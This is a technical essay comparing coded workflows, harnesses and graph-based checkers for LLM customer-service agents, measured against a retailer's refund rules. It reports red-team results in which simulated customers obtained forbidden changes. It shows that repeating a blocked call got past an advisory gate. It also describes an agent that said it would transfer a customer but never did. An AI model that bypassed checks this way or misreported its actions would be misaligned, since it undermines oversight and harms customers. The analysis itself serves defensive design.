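In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), Qiu, Ye and colleagues at Alibaba had experts write the whole procedure as a program. The program controls every branch and calls the model only for limited jobs, such as choosing a restaurant from a list. To prevent a plan from using the same restaurant twice, the code removes restaurants already in the plan from the list before passing it to the model.

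The main test was TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a system must plan a trip that meets the traveller's requests and some common-sense rules. Every system used Claude Sonnet 4. The coded workflow met every requirement in 35.56% of its plans, compared with 18.00% for the best alternative, a team of agents from Google called ATLAS, and 10.40% for a single agent that chose its own steps. The coded workflow took 10.2 steps on average, and the single agent took 14.0.

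The size of this advantage is doubtful. Qiu and colleagues report results on 1,000 test tasks, averaged over three runs, but no whole number of successes out of 1,000 or 3,000 gives the coded workflow's overall pass rate of 35.56%. A score of 64 out of 180 does, and the benchmark's separate validation set has 180 tasks. The coded workflow's two other overall pass rates also fit 180 tasks, but those for ATLAS don't, so the two systems may have been tested on different tasks. The counts of broken rules are also inconsistent. Qiu and colleagues count 11 violations of common-sense rules in 1,000 plans, but they report that only 54.44% of plans met all of these rules, which would mean that hundreds broke at least one.

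They also tried to separate the effect of the code from the effect of knowing the rules by giving the other systems every coded rule as text on 100 tasks. ATLAS then scored 24.50 and the coded workflow 37.20. This is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to put a rule in a prompt or in a program. The ranking favours code, but the scale of the 37.20 is unclear, because the paper defines the score as the average of two pass rates, and those rates average 71% for the coded workflow in the main test.

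The coded workflow violated the traveller's explicit requests, such as a budget limit, 336 times, compared with 265 for ATLAS. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to missing checks, which they could add. An otherwise careful refund workflow would fail in the same way if the retailer forgot to include the $500 threshold.

The paper's account of two production systems includes an order rule much like R1. To diagnose a Java program that has run out of memory, an engineer copies the contents of its memory. This briefly freezes the program, so the server must first stop receiving customers' requests. About six incidents a quarter involved a copy taken too early, and there were none after the team added a check that blocks the copy until the server is out of use. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and other things may have changed in those months, but the check makes it impossible to take the copy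 too early by that route.

Someone has to write these programs. The Java workflow took 332 lines of code, and one for leave requests took 87. People wrote 53 workflows with a model, and more than 90% passed their checks within five rounds of dialogue. Some of the rest needed a kind of branch or loop that the engine lacked. Others contained contradictory business rules, which the process owner had to reconcile before anyone could write the code. An agent with the same rules in its prompt would have started work without anyone noticing the contradiction.

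### Run-to-run variation and the wording of a plan

Dhage tested whether a fixed sequence of steps makes an agent's runs more alike. The two tasks, calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying the clauses of a contract, each had four consecutive steps. A layer of code called the *harness* allowed one tool per step, checked each result and limited retries. Two small open models ran each task 100 times under each condition. Dhage measured the share of runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common one.

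| Task and model | No harness | Harness | Harness with a checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses, Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Loan losses, Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract clauses, Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Contract clauses, Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The harness alone made the records less alike on the contract task because of trivial differences in wording. Before starting, the model wrote a plan in its own words, and a plan with "load_document" didn't match one with "Load Document". The models' tool calls and results were almost identical across successful runs, with or without the harness. Dhage then required a plan in a fixed format and had the software record a standard version of it, which removed the differences in wording.

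Much of the improvement therefore reflects what the log contains. The tasks were too simple to show whether a harness helps when an agent actually takes different routes. A retailer that measures consistency should compare tool calls, amounts and approvals, and ignore how the model describes what it will do.

With the checked plan, both models used about 15% to 17% fewer tokens than without a harness. Qwen was also 14% to 25% faster, but Gemma was 41% to 47% slower, possibly because it needed more attempts to produce a valid plan.

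In two of Qwen's loan runs, the model never made the required tool call, even after several retries, and the harness stopped the run.

### PolicyGuide: a graph that tells the agent what comes next

In the three experiments so far, every case follows a known procedure. Customers change their minds, ask two things at once and answer questions in the wrong order, so a customer service agent needs more freedom. *PolicyGuide* keeps the procedure in a graph but leaves the conversation to the agent. It works as follows:

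1. Before deployment, a model converts the policy and the list of tools into a graph. Each node is a step, such as asking for a customer number, looking up an order or permitting a call that changes data, and has a condition that shows when the step is complete. The researchers checked the graphs by hand but did not edit them.
2. Each time the customer writes, the software sends a second model the conversation, the tool results, the graph and the stored position of every open request.
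3. The second model starts from the stored position and checks one node after another until it finds a condition that isn't met. It accepts facts only from tool results, but a customer's message is enough to establish a choice or consent.
4. Ordinary code stores the new position and adds an instruction for the unfinished step to the agent's input.
5. The agent acts. If it tries to change data before the graph permits it, code blocks the call and consults the second model again.

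In a refund graph, the claim of a "very valid and very verified email" would not move the request past the identity check, because no tool result confirms it. The agent would receive an instruction to verify the customer, whereas a simple gate would only refuse the payment later.

The tests used τ²-bench, with GPT-5.4 as both the agent and the second model and four attempts at each task.

| Tasks | pass^4, agent alone | pass^4, with PolicyGuide | Policy requirements that depend on order |
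|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.46 | 0.62 | 2 of 43 |
| Shop | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 of 28 |
| Phone company (telecom) | 0.19 | 0.61 | 27 of 50 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.62 | |

Most of the gain came from the phone company, whose manual consists largely of steps in a fixed order, such as diagnosing a fault, having the customer change a setting, and then checking again. In the shop, where almost nothing has to follow a set order, the difference could be due to chance. The retailer's refund process is more like the shop's work. R1 and the approval in R3 are simple conditions that a gate can test when the agent requests the payment, so a graph would probably add little.

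PolicyGuide also scored higher than ToolGuard, IBM's generated checks, with a pass^4 of 0.62 against 0.52 in a comparison that covered only airline tasks. With 50 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.26, so the test doesn't show which is better. ToolGuard's checks are ordinary code, while PolicyGuide's second model costs about $0.40 per airline conversation. Conversations with PolicyGuide also took more than five times as long as those with the agent alone.

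The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. For the shop and the phone company, they used smaller sets of 40 tasks, so the scores differ slightly from those above.

| Version | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Agent with the graph in its prompt | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Second model with the policy as text | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
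| Second model with the graph (PolicyGuide) | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Putting the graph in the agent's prompt did little for the airline and phone company results and made the shop results much worse. A company that pastes its old flowchart into an agent's instructions should therefore not expect the agent to be as reliable as the flowchart was. Adding a second model without the graph also helped little. Results improved only when there was a graph and something outside the agent kept track of the current position in it.

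Runs that reached the right result still often broke the required order of steps. Two of the researchers wrote rules for the order of events in the phone company tasks and applied them to 160 runs. With PolicyGuide, 142 runs reached the right result, and 90 of those also followed the required order. With the agent alone, 79 runs reached the right result, and 28 of those followed the order.

### Where a check has to come

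*PolicyGuide* includes a theorem about what any checker of this kind can guarantee. A run's *first deviation* is the first action after which the run can no longer comply with the procedure. If the checker never makes a mistake and no action it rejects is ever carried out, then every run complies with the procedure if and only if the software consults the checker before every possible first deviation.

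If a check comes before each possible first deviation, the checker rejects all of them, so no run leaves the procedure. If one possible first deviation has no check before it, some run can reach that point and take the wrong step. A later check can't repair that run, because by definition no continuation of it complies with the procedure.

A gate on the refund function is therefore enough for R1, since only a refund can break R1. It isn't enough for rules about what the agent may tell a customer before the identity check. For each rule about the order of steps, the retailer can list the actions that could break it and then look for a check before each one.

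PolicyGuide doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The second model is a language model and can misjudge a step. The software consults it only when the customer writes and after a blocked call, so the agent can deviate between those moments. On 20 airline tasks, attackers posing as customers got a forbidden change in 8.7% of attempts with PolicyGuide, compared with 20.0% with the agent alone.

More seriously, the tested version only advises. After the code blocks one premature change, it lets further changes through until the customer writes again. The researchers designed it this way so the agent could recover without repeated interruptions. They then replayed 13 saved situations and made the agent's side repeat the blocked call. All 13 repeats went through, and when they tried ten repeats in each situation, all 130 did. A repeat also went through if the second model had crashed. The retailer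 could use such a guide to help the agent finish its work, but it would still need a gate for R1 that rejects every repeat of a blocked call.

### CUGA FLO: agents around an existing engine

A company that already has a workflow engine can keep it and use models at chosen points. CUGA FLO, the process harness that Fournier and Limonad built at IBM, does this at three levels, which a company can switch on separately. At the first, a model carries out a task that a script used to do. At the second, a model chooses the branch at a gateway. At the third, a model can change the course of the case. When a case reaches a chosen arrow in the diagram, the engine pauses and the model chooses whether to continue, skip the next task, jump to another one, swap two tasks, add or remove one, or end the case. The engine then carries out the choice if the company's list of permitted changes allows it.

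Fournier and Limonad illustrate all three with a loan application:

1. A model reads the applicant's finances and produces a credit score between 0 and 1. Its instructions forbid it to approve or reject the loan.
2. At the gateway, code tests whether the score is above 0.6. A model can then take the result and a written policy into account before it names the branch.
3. On the arrow that leads to approval, another model applies a written rule that applicant 4321 is under a regulatory restriction.
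4. The case ends with a task that grants the loan or one that sends a rejection.

Applicant 23 scores 0.6625 and passes the gateway. Nothing in the written rule applies to this applicant, who therefore gets the loan. Applicant 4321 scores 0.82 and also passes the gateway, but the model attached to the arrow sends the case to the rejection task. The rejection letter cites regulation and doesn't mention the credit score.

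The example shows how the parts fit together, but it has only two cases with the expected outcomes, so it gives no evidence of how often the models would get a case wrong. It does show where guarantees are lost. The gateway's written policy requires a score above 0.75 for loans over $50,000, but a $60,000 application with a score of 0.70 passes the coded test, and only the model's reading of the policy prevents its approval. The restriction on applicant 4321 is even weaker. One line of code could enforce it every time, but here the loan is issued if the model answers "continue".

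For the retailer's rules, the levels compare as follows:

| What the model decides | R1, identity before refund | R3, second approval above $500 | R5, notice within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to carry out a task | Holds if the identity check itself is code | Holds if the amount is right | The engine starts the notice task |
| Which branch to take | Holds if the check comes before the branch | Depends on the model | The engine starts the task if every branch leads to it |
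| Changes to the flow | Fails if the model can jump past the check | Fails if the model can jump past the approval | Fails if the model can end the case or remove the task |

R2 and R4 hold at every level, provided that the payment function still goes through the database constraints.

In the first row, the steps can keep their order while R1 is still broken. If the retailer hands the identity check to a model as a task, the engine will record the task as complete and move on, even if the model accepted "my very verified email" as proof.

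The list of permitted changes only partly restricts the model. In the loan example, the model may not skip the next task, but it may jump to any task that hasn't run yet, which can also bypass the next task. The list also applies to the whole process and can't be set separately for each task. To limit the model to "continue" and "jump to staff review", the retailer would have to add its own check on the destination of each jump.

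An advantage of the third level is that staff can add a rule like the one about applicant 4321 by editing a text file, without changing the diagram. The rule takes effect at once, even for cases already in progress. This is useful when a regulator asks for an urgent change, but it also means that one careless edit can alter hundreds of open cases before anyone has tested it.

### Does a fixed order bring back brittleness?

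One objection to these designs is that putting the order of steps back in code makes unforeseen requests, such as the widow's letter about the camera, hard to handle again, as they are in a workflow engine.

*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) seems to provide evidence for the objection. In the study, models handled each of 650 business procedures in two ways. In one, the model wrote a complete workflow in advance, which then ran without the model. In the other, the model chose each step after seeing the result of the last. Choosing step by step was more accurate for every model, although the gap has shrunk from 40.67 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.53 for Claude Opus 5. It also took 23.2 times as many model calls.

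But the correct answers in this benchmark came from running existing workflows, so a fixed order of steps could handle all 3,220 test cases. The models' workflows did worse because they were not as well written as the existing ones, and because the models had to write them without seeing the details of a case, which the step-by-step version had from the start. This result is a reason to test workflows that models write. Letting the models revise their workflows after trial runs raised accuracy by about six points on average. The result provides little evidence about how a good workflow handles a request outside its scope.

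Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *FlowAgent*, tested that situation more directly, with simulated customers who changed their minds halfway, skipped steps or gave irrelevant answers. FlowAgent lists what each step requires instead of prescribing a full sequence. For example, an agent must check the hospital before the department and the department before the available appointments. Software warns the model which steps aren't available yet and rejects a step whose requirements aren't met. If a customer switches hospitals, the agent goes back to the first check.

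On the researchers' own set of workflows, GPT-4o with these controls completed 67.7% of ordinary conversations and 32.0% of those with unexpected turns. With the workflow only in the prompt, it completed 62.5% and 18.0%. In a further test, removing the controls lowered success on conversations with unexpected turns from 57.3% to 43.8%. Most of that drop came from removing the warnings, and little came from removing the ability to reject a step.

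The study used old models and did not include a rigid flowchart, the design the objection is about. Still, it suggests that much of the brittleness comes from fixing more than the rules require. A flowchart for refunds may require the order number before the reason for the return, although no rule does. R1 requires only that the identity check come before the payment. If the retailer codes that requirement and leaves the rest of the conversation open, a customer can begin wherever she likes.

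When a system matches requests to tested workflows, some requests will still fit none of them. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) describes the options for handling these requests. The strictest option can't serve them immediately. A looser one lets the agent chain several workflows together, but nobody has tested the combinations. Another lets an ordinary agent improvise an answer while a new workflow is built for next time, so the current customer gets only an ordinary agent's reliability.

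Letting an agent improvise on unusual refund requests is risky if it applies fewer checks, because a fraudster can write an unusual letter to reach it. The retailer can avoid this by giving the agent the same refund function, with the same checks, that every other route uses. For the widow's camera, the agent could look up the order, work out what the returned parts are worth and draft a proposal for store credit. The case would then join the normal path at the identity check and go on to approval and payment.

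The system also has to recognise when a request fits no branch. A model that must choose among "return", "exchange" and "complaint" will choose one of them, and a widow whose request fits none may end up with a refund to a card that no longer exists. One of the production systems at Alibaba sorts crash reports from an Android app. When it reaches a type of crash for which it has no procedure, the engine stops with a message identifying the missing procedure. When Qiu and colleagues removed one of the later checks as a test, the workflow attributed a crash to a file that didn't exist. If a case stops, staff have to spend time on it, but they can see what is missing and decide whether to add a branch.

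Fixed procedures also help less when the work is discovery. In simulated science experiments, Qiu and colleagues' method solved 56.7% of 30 tasks, compared with 43.3% for an agent with the same model. Both failed on tasks such as working out how a trait is inherited. Unlike the steps for most refunds, the steps for these tasks can't be written down beforehand.

### Securing the notice in R5

R5 is the rule that benefits most from an engine. Some of PolicyGuide's failures were omissions like a forgotten notice. Eight of its 18 failed runs on the phone company test ended with the agent writing that the customer needed a human colleague but never making the call that transfers the conversation.

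An engine can take the step out of the agent's hands:

1. The agent or a clerk asks to close a case. Code marks the case as closed and, in the same database transaction, creates a notice task with the closing time.
2. The engine asks a model to draft the message and waits at most ten minutes.
3. Code adds the amount and the date from the database. If there is no usable draft, the engine uses a standard text.
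4. The engine sends the message and tries again until the mail service confirms that it has accepted it.
5. If there is no confirmation after 20 hours, the engine puts the case on a list for staff, who have four hours to reach the customer another way.

The model can improve the notice's wording but can't stop it from being sent. If the model fails to answer, the customer gets a plainer message. Step 1 closes the case and creates the task in a single transaction because a crash between the two would otherwise lose the notice without any trace.

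In a system like CUGA FLO, the retailer should run these steps as a separate process whose flow no model can change. Otherwise, a model that decides to end a case early could also cancel the message telling the customer. The process should start from the database record of the closure, not from the agent's tool call, so that customers are also notified when a clerk closes a case by hand in the order system.
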